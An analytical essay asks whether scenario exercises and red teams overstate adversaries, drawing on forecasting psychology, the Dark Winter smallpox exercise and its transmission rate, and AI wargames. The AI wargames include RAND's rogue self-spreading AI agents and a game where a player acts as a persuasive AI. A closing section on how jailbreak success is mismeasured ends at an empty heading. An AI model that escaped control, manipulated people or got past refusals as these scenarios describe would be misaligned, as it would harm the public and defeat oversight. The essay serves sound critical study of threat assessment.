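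Together with Garthoff's figures, these studies suggest that American analysts forecast far too many Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, too few in the 1960s, and too rapid a modernisation from the mid-1970s. Each error may have helped cause the next, as analysts tried not to repeat the mistake they had just been criticised for. Jervis had warned in general terms that "those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes."

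All these studies concern one adversary and mostly one kind of weapon, which satellites could photograph. A broader study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that the analysts were generally accurate, and more hesitant than they needed to be. The forecasts covered many kinds of political events, so they don't show whether analysts expect adversaries to be bolder than they are. They do show, though, that people can forecast foreign events fairly well when they state probabilities and someone later checks the results, but Red players' judgments are hardly ever tested this way.

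## Does a vivid scenario make an attack seem more likely?

People who spend an afternoon on an exercise about an imaginary blackout may leave thinking that a real one is more likely, even if they have learned nothing new about gangs or power grids. Psychologists have been testing versions of this idea since the 1970s. Their participants were mostly students, forecasters and political experts answering questions on paper, so applying the results to exercises takes some inference.

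### A crisis with an extra event

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

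At least one of these averages must be wrong, because any future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. For any two events, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). P(B given A) can't be more than 1, so P(A and B) can't exceed P(A). Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

Two other pairs of questions gave similar results. The flood question went to students, and the other two went to the forecasters.

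| Event on its own | Average estimate | Event with a possible cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the superpowers suspend relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |

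A motive can make an event seem more likely, just as a cause can. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possibilities by probability. The students ranked "he killed an employee" slightly below "he killed an employee to prevent him from talking to the police", although he could have had many other reasons for the killing. This complicates the advice to ask what an adversary would gain from an attack. An attack without a motive deserves suspicion, but a Red player who supplies a clever motive may make an unlikely attack more convincing than it should be.

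The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that people who saw the short question couldn't have taken it to mean "a suspension without an invasion", because they never saw the version with the invasion. However, they may not have thought of Poland. In that case, the extra detail reminded the second group of a real route to a crisis, and the mistake may have been that 0.14 percent was too low, not that 0.47 percent was too high. The experiment can't show which estimate was wrong, so it doesn't show that detailed scenarios always make people overestimate a threat.

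The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In a problem about a health survey, 65 percent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The error rate fell to 31 percent when students also had to estimate how many men were over 55, to 25 percent when the question asked about "100 participants" instead of percentages, and to 11 percent with both changes.

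Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't measure how common the fallacy is in ordinary life. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. But exercises seldom prompt players to think this way. Players see one gang attack once, and nobody asks them how many gangs out of 100 would succeed.

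### Seven likely steps

Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities from scenarios tend to overestimate a plan's chance of success. Each step in a successful plan looks likely, while each of the many ways it could fail looks unlikely.

Suppose the extortion gang has to complete seven steps to black out the four grid operators:

1. Get a tool that works against the operators' systems.
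2. Break into the first operator's office network.
3. Get from there into the equipment that controls the power.
4. Do the same at the other three operators.
5. Stay hidden until the chosen night.
6. Cut the power at all four operators together.
7. Stop the engineers from restoring it within minutes.

If each step has a 70 percent chance of working once the previous ones have worked, the gang has a 49 percent chance of completing the first two steps, a 24 percent chance of completing the first four, and about an 8 percent chance (0.7⁷) of completing all seven.

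An umpire can turn this 8 percent into a certainty by considering one step at a time and allowing whatever is more likely than not. All seven steps then pass, and the attack succeeds in every game. An umpire with the same opinions about what the gang can do, but who rolled dice for each step, would let the attack succeed in about one game in twelve.

The calculation can also make an attack look too difficult, because it allows the gang only one attempt at each step and no other route. If the gang could try each step twice, with the same chance both times and no risk that a failure would alert the operators, its chance per step would rise to 91 percent and its chance of completing all seven to about 52 percent. Multiplying the probabilities is a good check on a story in which everything works, but the result depends heavily on whether the attacker can recover from mistakes.

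### More ways for the attack to happen

A scenario can also gain credibility when players think of several ways it might come about. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994), where they proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A description's support is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If *s*(H) is the support for a hypothesis and *s*(A) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of the hypothesis is *s*(H) ÷ (*s*(H) + *s*(A)).

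Breaking a description into specific possibilities, known as unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind. Suppose "a gang causes a blackout this year" has a support of 1 and "no gang causes a blackout this year" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of a blackout is 10 percent. The players then discuss stolen passwords, a bribed engineer and a compromised supplier, and the total support for a blackout rises to 2. The judged probability rises to 2 ÷ 11, or 18 percent, although the players have learned no new facts.

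Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the players had instead discussed all the ways a gang might fail, or decide not to try, and doubled the support for "no blackout" to 18, their estimate would have fallen to about 5 percent. An exercise about a blackout naturally spends much more time on how one could happen than on why it might not.

Later experiments found that unpacking doesn't always work this way. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that naming typical examples of a category made no difference to its judged probability, and that naming unusual ones lowered it. They attributed the drop to people thinking about the category too narrowly after seeing unusual examples. If so, players who spend an afternoon on an unusual route to a blackout could end up thinking blackouts less likely. Still, professional intelligence analysts have been susceptible to unpacking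 effects, even after training in a structured method for comparing hypotheses.

### Experts who imagined Canada breaking up

The most relevant evidence on expert opinion comes from the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected and checked experts' forecasts for almost 20 years. As part of this work, he tested the scenario exercises that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. He asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, and about the future of the Japanese economy.

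According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities for Canada's future at first added up to 100 percent, as they should. After the experts worked through more detailed branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and hostility between the two sides, their probabilities added up to 158 percent on average. Thinking about each possible future had made it seem more likely, and the experts hadn't lowered their probabilities for the others to compensate.

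Some experts' estimates rose far more than others'. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their totals rose to 209 percent. Econlib (2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected, and that hedgehogs were less affected because they scoffed at odd possibilities. Organisers of exercises probably want knowledgeable, open-minded participants, but an exercise may inflate those people's estimates the most.

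Making people adjust their probabilities until they add up to 100 percent would remove the distortion only if every estimate had grown by the same proportion. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that imagining change had a larger effect than imagining the status quo. Suppose an expert starts at 10 percent for a break-up and 90 percent for no break-up, and the exercise raises these to 60 and 98 percent. Scaling them to total 100 leaves the break-up at 38 percent, almost four times the original estimate.

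Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. After adjusting their totals, they didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Canada stayed together, so raising the probability of a break-up made their forecasts worse. But LeCompte describes the evidence for lost accuracy as limited, and two topics are too few to show that scenarios usually make forecasts worse. Tetlock's experts were also assigning probabilities to branches, and a live opponent or a roomful of colleagues might have made the effect stronger or weaker.

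Tetlock later taught forecasters to watch for this problem. In a 2015 class published by Edge, he said that people are tempted to judge a forecast by whether it is an interesting story instead of whether it is accurate. He also said that scenarios can be useful, because imagining how the past could have turned out differently helps people remember how uncertain they were before they knew the outcome.

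### Is imagining an event enough?

Tetlock's experts had to think about causes and probabilities, but simpler experiments suggest that just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

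The effect was inconsistent in Carroll's second experiment, in which 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Imagining something can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In another experiment, students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. When the symptoms were familiar ones such as headaches and muscle aches, students who imagined having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. When the symptoms were vague or internal, such as an inflamed liver, those who imagined it thought they were less likely to catch it. If exercises work in the same way, they may make a blackout seem more likely and a slow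 theft of data seem less likely, whatever the real probabilities.

### Have players' beliefs changed?

Researchers could test this directly by asking players for the probability of an attack before and after an exercise, and comparing their answers with those of people who read the same factual briefing but didn't play. Such studies seem to be rare for wargames and AI exercises. Facilitators have reported that AI games changed players' beliefs, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the game or the briefing caused the change.

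The closest measurement for AI comes from a debate. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2025) brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After long discussions, the median estimate of the risk was still 20 percent among the worried participants and 0.12 percent among the sceptics, so hearing detailed arguments about disaster evidently doesn't persuade everyone. But these people had firm opinions and heard both sides, whereas an official new to the subject may hear only about the attack.

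A vivid scenario can even make beliefs more accurate if people also get good numbers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers asked 735 people to estimate the risk of infection where they lived, then told them the actual risk. People who had first imagined a scenario involving the disease learned more from being surprised by the figure. An exercise about gangs could do something similar by telling players how often such attacks have succeeded, if that is known.

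### When a change of mind is justified

An exercise can give players good reason to change their beliefs. Suppose the committee in the invented exercise tries to call the four grid operators and discovers that its emergency phones depend on the public grid. Because the phones are real, the officials would be right to conclude that a blackout would do more damage than they had thought, but they would have learned nothing about how many gangs would try to cause one. The danger of an attack depends on how likely someone is to attempt it, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how much damage it would do, and an exercise may provide evidence about only one of these.

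A player can test whether a changed estimate is justified by asking whether the exercise would have gone differently if the world were different. If Red would have ordered the four break-ins, and the umpire would have allowed them, whether or not real gangs could carry them out, the attack's success in the exercise is no evidence of what gangs can do. A player who began with an estimate of 2 percent should therefore keep it.

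Unlike a scenario, a test of the real equipment can provide evidence. Suppose the officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the operators' systems have a serious weakness. They arrange a test that would report a serious weakness 80 percent of the time if there were one and 20 percent of the time if there weren't. If the test reports a weakness, they should raise their estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63 percent.

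New ideas are harder to classify. If Red points out that all four operators use the same supplier, and this proves true, the officials have good reason to think a joint attack is easier than they had assumed. If Red only suggests that the operators might share a supplier, the officials have a question to look into. They may raise their estimate a little if they had never considered the possibility, but not if their original estimate already allowed for routes they hadn't thought of.

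## How capable is the adversary in exercises on biological attacks and on AI?

Officials in an exercise can see how well their own plans work, but they usually have to take the adversary's abilities on trust. When designers script the adversary, they write those abilities down, so outsiders can compare them with evidence. Critics did this with Dark Winter, a 2001 American exercise about a smallpox attack, using doctors' records of the many outbreaks that occurred before vaccination ended the disease. There is no similar record for checking exercises about AI.

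### An attacker without a name

On 22 and 23 June 2001, a group of mostly former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to play the US National Security Council during a smallpox outbreak. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. The main designers came from a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University and from the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security. *Dark Winter*, the organisers' own account, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, reports that the disease spread to 25 American states and 15 other countries in 13 simulated days.

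The attacker hardly appears in *Dark Winter* (2001), an exercise script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense. When the first meeting opens, doctors have confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City, nobody has claimed responsibility, and the FBI has no credible leads. An official tells the council that someone could plausibly have diverted the virus from a laboratory, and would then have faced "no major technical problems" in growing and spreading it. The players couldn't test this claim because they didn't know who the attacker was, and so knew nothing about the attacker's skills, budget or past failures.

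The designers also assumed that each patient would infect 10 other people. Milton Leitenberg, a biological-weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, objected that this was about three times the historical average. Bain and Cirincione (2006) endorsed his criticism in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*.

This number matters so much because its effect compounds. Suppose an attack infects 100 people and nobody intervenes. After three more rounds of infection, there will have been 4,000 cases if each patient infects 3 others, and 111,100 if each infects 10.

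A higher rate also makes the players' job harder. An outbreak shrinks only when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so the players have to cut transmission by more than two-thirds if the rate starts at 3 and by more than nine-tenths if it starts at 10. Leitenberg complained that inflated rates make disaster almost certain whatever the players do.

### Was 10 a reasonable number?

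Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, of a British research centre at Porton Down, estimated how smallpox would spread in a modern industrial country, allowing for remaining immunity from childhood vaccination. CIDRAP News summarised their results in *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001). Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), modelled a deliberate release in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War.

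| Who chose or estimated the number | People infected by each patient |
|---|---|
| Dark Winter's designers | 10 |
| Gani and Leach | 4–6, but perhaps 10–12 until doctors recognise the disease |
| Meltzer and colleagues | 3, which they considered higher than most historical averages |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Median of 2 for the first patients in an outbreak, with a range of 0–38 |

The organisers defend this by arguing that European outbreaks had shown that one patient could infect 10 to 20 others, and that smallpox had never struck a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as today's. The point about vaccination is a good one, because a patient who infected 2 people when half of those they met were immune might have infected about 4 if nobody had been.

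But immunity alone probably can't explain the difference between 2 and 10. Dark Winter's briefers estimated that 80 percent of Americans were susceptible. A rate of 2 in the old outbreaks would imply a rate of 10 in such a population only if about 84 percent of people in the old outbreaks had been immune. Bhatnagar and colleagues note that most people in those countries had been vaccinated in childhood, but few adults had been vaccinated recently. This calculation is inconclusive because isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts also lowered the rates in the old outbreaks.

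Gani and Leach's estimate is the most useful here because it accounts for immunity. They thought estimates of around 2 had ignored immunity, and that estimates of 10 to 20 came from unusual outbreaks. By their estimate, Leitenberg's historical average of 3 is too low for a modern population, and Dark Winter's 10 is about twice what it should be.

Their higher figure of 10 to 12 applies only until doctors recognise the disease and hospitals take precautions. In Dark Winter, doctors recognised it about as early as they could have, since the script puts the attack on 1 December and laboratory confirmation by 9 December, with an incubation period of 9 to 17 days. Ten might have been reasonable for a few patients in crowded emergency rooms, but it is hard to justify for the whole epidemic.

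According to *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006), the designers based their assumptions about the disease largely on a 1972 epidemic in Yugoslavia. In a 2001 opinion column for Fox News, Steven Milloy reported that one patient in that epidemic had infected 38 people, which CDC researchers considered probably a record. Thirty-eight is also the highest figure in the review of 51 outbreaks. About half of those outbreaks had a transmission rate of 1 or less, but people are much more likely to forget an outbreak that ends after one patient.

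Spread within hospitals also explains many of the high numbers. The median rate was 12 in the outbreaks that spread mainly within hospitals and 1 in those that stayed mainly in the community. So the designers' figure was realistic for a hospital that had unknowingly admitted a smallpox patient, but they applied it to a country that knew it was under attack.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security now describes the inputs to the exercise's modelling as fictional. A stress test can use a fictional transmission rate, but the players weren't told that this one was fictional. Their briefing stated that "historically" a single case had infected 13 to 20 others, and mentioned a German hospital patient who infected 30 people without leaving his room. Gani and Leach estimate that, among unvaccinated people over the previous three centuries, each case usually infected 3.5 to 6 others.

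### Which of Dark Winter's lessons depended on the number?

O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002) that they built the exercise to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in a bioterrorist attack. Some of its lessons would probably have been the same with a lower transmission rate. Federal and state officials would still have disagreed about who was in charge, and hospitals would still have had few isolation rooms.

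Dark Winter's officials faced a shortage of vaccine, with 12 million doses. In the model by Meltzer and colleagues, an attack infects 100 people with smallpox, and each patient infects 3 others. The authorities then isolate a quarter of the remaining infectious patients each day, while vaccination cuts transmission by a third. The outbreak ends after a year and about 4,200 cases. At the median of 2,155 doses per case in past outbreaks, the modeled outbreak would use about 9 million doses, fewer than Dark Winter's officials had.

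That doesn't make 12 million a safe stockpile. Meltzer and colleagues thought 40 million would be adequate, and frightened people far from any patient would demand vaccine too. In the exercise, Oklahoma's governor wanted to promise it to all 3.5 million people in his state within 72 hours. Still, the shortage, unlike the confusion between federal and state officials, depended partly on a number that was probably too high.

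Dark Winter also did much more than test plans. The anthropologist Andrew Lakoff describes the exercise in *Unprepared* as part of an effort by biodefence advocates to convince officials that the threat was serious. A month after playing the president, Nunn told a congressional hearing that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Scientific American later reported that a government plan to vaccinate up to 10.5 million Americans relied partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. The magazine called Dark Winter the gravest of the scenarios.

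### Giving terrorists the skills of a state

Leitenberg's broader criticism was that designers gave terrorists abilities that only states had, if anyone did. He blamed this partly on the word "bioterrorism", because using it for every kind of biological attack made it easy to attribute the achievements of a large government programme to a small group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes a similar complaint and adds that exercises have routinely ignored how hard it is to organise such an attack.

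His main example was Atlantic Storm, a January 2005 exercise that shared some of Dark Winter's designers. Its designers lowered the transmission rate, which had drawn the most criticism, to 3 for the first round of infections and 0.25 for the second. But they gave a splinter group of al-Qaeda a form of smallpox that neither the American nor the Soviet weapons programme had managed to make. The group released it in six cities over four days.

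Leitenberg compared this group with what American forces had learned about the real al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. They had found rudimentary equipment and no sign that the organisation could grow viruses. Its one member with a biology degree had been under arrest since December 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, had also tried for years to make a biological weapon and failed.

Tara O'Toole, one of the designers, called the scenario "very conservative". She cited a Pentagon project from the late 1990s in which, she said, about four people, only one of them trained in biology, had made a harmless stand-in for anthrax with equipment they had bought. Leitenberg replied that the team had 8 to 10 members, many with postgraduate degrees, and that experienced weapons specialists checked their work. The project was meant to find out whether such a laboratory could be detected, so its organisers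 made sure the team would succeed. It also involved no viruses. If his description is right, the project is little evidence of what an unassisted group could do with smallpox.

A better defence would be that Atlantic Storm was about how governments would respond, so the players didn't need to know how the terrorists had managed to carry out the attack. Leitenberg didn't criticise how the scenario unfolded after the release. But he pointed out that the players never saw the assumptions about the terrorists, that none of them seems to have questioned whether the attack was plausible, and that a newspaper columnist then called the scenario "eminently plausible".

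Atlantic Storm's audience may also have affected its adversary. Within months, the organisers repeated the exercise for 28 of the 34 members of the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, and this time the terrorists followed the smallpox with anthrax attacks in major cities. The terrorists needed no extra time or staff to acquire anthrax, which shows how easily designers can add an ability. But a single case can't show that designers make adversaries stronger for legislators.

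### RAND's scripted crises

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises follow much the same format as Dark Winter. In a typical one, 10 to 16 people play a committee of the National Security Council for two hours, and the designers have written both turns of the crisis in advance. RAND ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. He describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

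RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times in 2025, with about 50 participants in all. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

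The death toll is modest for a scenario of this kind. The more ambitious assumption is that AI agents could spread so widely and keep operating while governments tried to stop them. The exercise is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants are to assume that technology in general hasn't changed much and that today's vulnerabilities remain, yet the AI is far more capable than any in use in 2025. This combination is possible, since AI companies release new models much faster than water companies replace their equipment, but it needs some supporting evidence.

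In Robot Insurgency, how widely the AI agents have spread affects the players much as the transmission rate did in Dark Winter. Many participants told Smith and colleagues that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already reached so many systems. Epidemiologists could compare Dark Winter's transmission rate of 10 with centuries of outbreaks. The summary of Robot Insurgency gives no rate at which the agents copy themselves, and there has been no outbreak of rogue AI agents to compare such a rate with.

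Smith and colleagues don't claim that this crisis is likely. They describe artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual task a human can) as hypothetical. They also write that it is unclear how people might lose control of an AI, and that they chose this risk because many people think it could be very large. They do make one general forecast, that American policy on such AI will probably develop through crises rather than laws passed in advance.

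The format also favours bad news. Across the series, the second turn usually makes the crisis worse, though it sometimes just takes an unexpected direction. Real investigators sometimes find that an incident was smaller than they had feared, but a second turn about a false alarm would leave participants with little to discuss. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to "help sharpen the discussion". They don't say that the changes made the AI more dangerous, but a designer who revises a scenario according to how well people discuss it faces the same temptation as a Red player who watches the room's reactions.

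Some of the participants' conclusions don't depend much on the adversary. Because they couldn't tell whether China, terrorists or an AI had attacked, they looked for measures that would help in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating compromised data centres. These would be worth considering even if rogue AI agents turned out to be much less capable than the scripted ones. Participants also wanted to better understand a rogue AI's psychology, but that aim is much more specific to the scenario.

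### A virus nobody meant to release

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

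Because the release is an accident, the designers don't have to explain why anyone would want to start a pandemic. They still assume that an AI model can produce such a virus. The race that follows also depends on how much risk governments and armed groups would accept. Having just watched a pandemic get out of hand, they might want such a weapon more than before, or they might want nothing to do with it.

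One of the main issues the participants debated was whether AI is a "force multiplier or a game changer" for biological threats. Shenk and colleagues present the exercises as preparation for an uncertain future, and their summary gives no probability for the scenario. The participants' top priority was better surveillance and early warning of disease, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

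A third scenario in the series leaves more doubt about the adversary's ability. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claims to have built it already and asks the government for help.

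Participants in Two Moonshots had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement were true. They could decide that China was unlikely to meet its deadline, whereas players in Robot Insurgency had to accept that the agents had taken over factories. Spotting exaggerated claims can therefore be part of what players practise in Two Moonshots.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, whose president had come up with the idea for Dark Winter, hosted the July 2026 exercise for members of Congress. The adversary was China, which used AI to strengthen its cyberattacks. Legislators know something about China's aims and past behaviour, so they can question whether it would attack American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. They are less able to judge how much AI would add to what Chinese hackers can already do, so an exaggeration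 of AI's contribution could most easily escape notice.

### When other teams are the adversary

In Intelligence Rising, a team's adversary is any other team that gets in its way, so nobody has to script one. The teams represent governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, and all of them are trying to develop radically transformative AI.

The three lead facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. An independent interviewer then helped them identify patterns. They know the game very well, but their findings are considered recollections rather than a count of moves.

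Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) was one of the most common events across all the games. A real government that has fallen behind has the same obvious reason to steal as a team in that position, so the players may be judging a government's willingness to steal quite well.

Players are more likely to misjudge how often theft works, since they don't have to get into a well-guarded company, find the right files and copy an enormous amount of data unnoticed, as a real spy service would. Suppose teams attempt a theft in 30 of 40 games and succeed in 24. If real governments would try just as often but succeed only a fifth of the time, the games would show four times as many successful thefts as they should, even though no player had chosen an unrealistic move.

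The games also tend to end badly. The teams often divide into national blocs, and the losing bloc often uses military force to stop the winning bloc from deploying its AI. Some real governments might do this too, if they believed a rival was about to gain permanent control. But a team on its last turn can start a war without facing the consequences that a real government would.

The facilitators write that running the game has made them significantly more worried about a war over AI. They may have good reasons, because watching 43 groups struggle to reach an agreement can reveal obstacles that nobody had thought of. Whether the experience should also raise their estimate of the chance of war depends on how accurately the players behaved like governments and on the game's rules, including the assumed speed of AI progress.

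The players may not have played their roles accurately. They were more at ease in Western roles than in others, which matters because most Western players' adversary is China. Even Americans weren't good at switching quickly between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. If they find it hard to imagine a president whose speeches they have heard for years, they will probably find it harder to imagine the Chinese Communist Party's leadership.

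Players grew more confident in their roles over the four years, but the facilitators caution that more confident players may not be more accurate. A hesitant player may leave China passive, and a confident one may give it bold, coherent plans based on a caricature. Both portrayals would be inaccurate, but the second would probably be more convincing to the other participants.

The game's two purposes also conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want it to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A game in which the teams reach a sensible agreement by the second turn would be just as useful for exploring the future, but it would raise much less awareness.

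### A person playing an AI

In the exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, one participant plays the AI. The organisers set its goals by dice, as they did for Steven Adler, or draw them from a distribution. The player still decides how the AI pursues those goals, and the other participants decide how to react.

Participants disagree about whether this makes the AI too strong or too weak. Adler thought his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher who has also written about the exercise, doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as the one played in it.

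They could both be right, because planning and persuasion are different abilities. A player whose plans are too weak can still be unrealistically persuasive, because the other participants have only a few hours, nothing real depends on their decision, and they may go along with a weak argument to keep the game moving. A real company deciding whether to trust its AI with more computers could spend weeks checking the AI's claims.

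However, a real AI would have some advantages the player lacks. It could hold thousands of conversations at once and tailor each to the listener. Kwa's doubt is therefore a reasonable warning about one exercise rather than a measurement of what AI can do.

China was also an adversary, and one of the organisers thought it could have been played more aggressively. An exercise can therefore exaggerate an AI's powers of persuasion while understating a rival government's willingness to take risks. Someone who remembers only that "the AI won" won't be able to tell which of these affected the result.

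### Has anyone measured the exaggeration?

The formats leave room for exaggeration at different points, depending on who decides what the adversary can do.

| Exercise | Who decides what the adversary does | Where exaggeration could most easily enter |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | The designers | How fast the disease spreads, and how easily the attacker obtains it |
| RAND's Infinite Potential series | The designers | How far the AI or virus has spread, and a second turn that usually brings worse news |
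| Intelligence Rising | The players, within the facilitators' rules | How often thefts succeed, and how readily governments go to war at the end |
| AI Futures Project | One participant for the AI, and others for its rivals | How easily the AI persuades the people around it |

Of the assumptions in these exercises, only Dark Winter's transmission rate has been thoroughly compared with real events, and the researchers who made that comparison possible were measuring a disease, not an attacker. How much the rate exaggerates depends on the estimate it is compared with. Dark Winter's figure of ten new infections per case is five times the median in the post-war outbreaks, but only about twice Gani and Leach's estimate for a modern country.

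In the AI exercises, RAND's researchers wanted to know which issues, capabilities and plans participants considered important in a crisis, and the Intelligence Rising facilitators wanted to identify recurring strategies and lessons for policymakers. Neither group set out to test whether its adversaries were realistic, so we can't tell from their reports whether the adversaries are too strong on the whole, or by how much.

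Researchers could partly measure whether these exercises exaggerate the adversary. The Intelligence Rising facilitators could record how often thefts succeed in future games and ask security specialists, without showing them the results, how often they would expect such attempts to succeed. RAND could run the same scenario with a fast-spreading AI for some groups and a slow-spreading one for others, to see which recommendations change. Researchers can also test, on real systems under controlled conditions, whether a model has a few of the scripted AI's abilities, such as breaking into a computer and copying itself there.

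## Do technical red teams overstate what attackers can do with AI?

A technical red team attacks the real system, so no umpire has to guess whether the attack works. The team can still exaggerate how much its success would help a criminal, because someone who gets a forbidden answer out of a language model still has much more to do to carry out an attack.

### What testers get rewarded for

Researchers build reputations by publishing new jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak that works 95 percent of the time makes a better paper than one that works 10 percent of the time. Bounty programmes pay outsiders for each flaw, and a company's own testers earn praise for finding serious problems before release. Testers can earn any of these rewards for an attack that would be of little use to a criminal, so they face the same temptation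 as a Red player whose audience can judge only how interesting a move is.

This is an inference from how the rewards work, since little published evidence exists on how bounties or prizes affect what testers claim. Other incentives favor understatement. For example, a company that wants to release its model soon has a reason to prefer a test that finds nothing.

Better evidence is available on the claims made for jailbreaks. In the early 2020s many papers reported jailbreak success rates close to 100 percent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, thought that developers of jailbreaks substantially exaggerated their effectiveness perhaps more often than not. Yong and colleagues, for example, had reported a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 and printed the beginning of an answer that looked like instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried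 to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly empty or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives.

They blamed this on the lack of a standard test and didn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. Each team had to choose its own questions and grading method. Models would have answered some of the questions anyway, so a "success" on those didn't break any safeguard. Many graders also counted any answer that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing useful.

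To measure the exaggeration, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers from four models, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and compared the median human rating with the scores from automated graders.

| How the automated grader works | Average difference from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Looks for phrases that signal a refusal | +0.48 |
| Asks a model whether the answer is a refusal | +0.35 |
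| Asks a model whether the answer contains a given kind of harmful information | +0.23 |
| Asks GPT-4 how harmful the answer is | +0.21 |
| Asks a model how badly the answer violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines | +0.15 |
| Uses HarmBench, a model trained to recognise successful attacks | +0.01 |
| Uses OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 |
| Uses StrongREJECT, the new grader | +0.01 |

The simplest grader was also bad at ranking jailbreaks by how dangerous they were. Its ranking had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the jailbreaks it rated most dangerous tended to be the ones that people rated least dangerous. A developer who used it to decide what to fix first would have started with the wrong jailbreaks.

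StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of 0. If the model answers, the score is the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. An answer rated 0.25 on each would score 0.25, while a grader that only looks for refusals would give it 1.

But a convincing answer can be wrong, and the StrongREJECT grader is not instructed to check facts against a reliable source. Its instructions, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), are to give the higher score when in doubt. Souly and colleagues also chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made the test safe to publish, but even a perfect score is weak evidence of how much a jailbreak would help an attacker.

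### Are the answers accurate?

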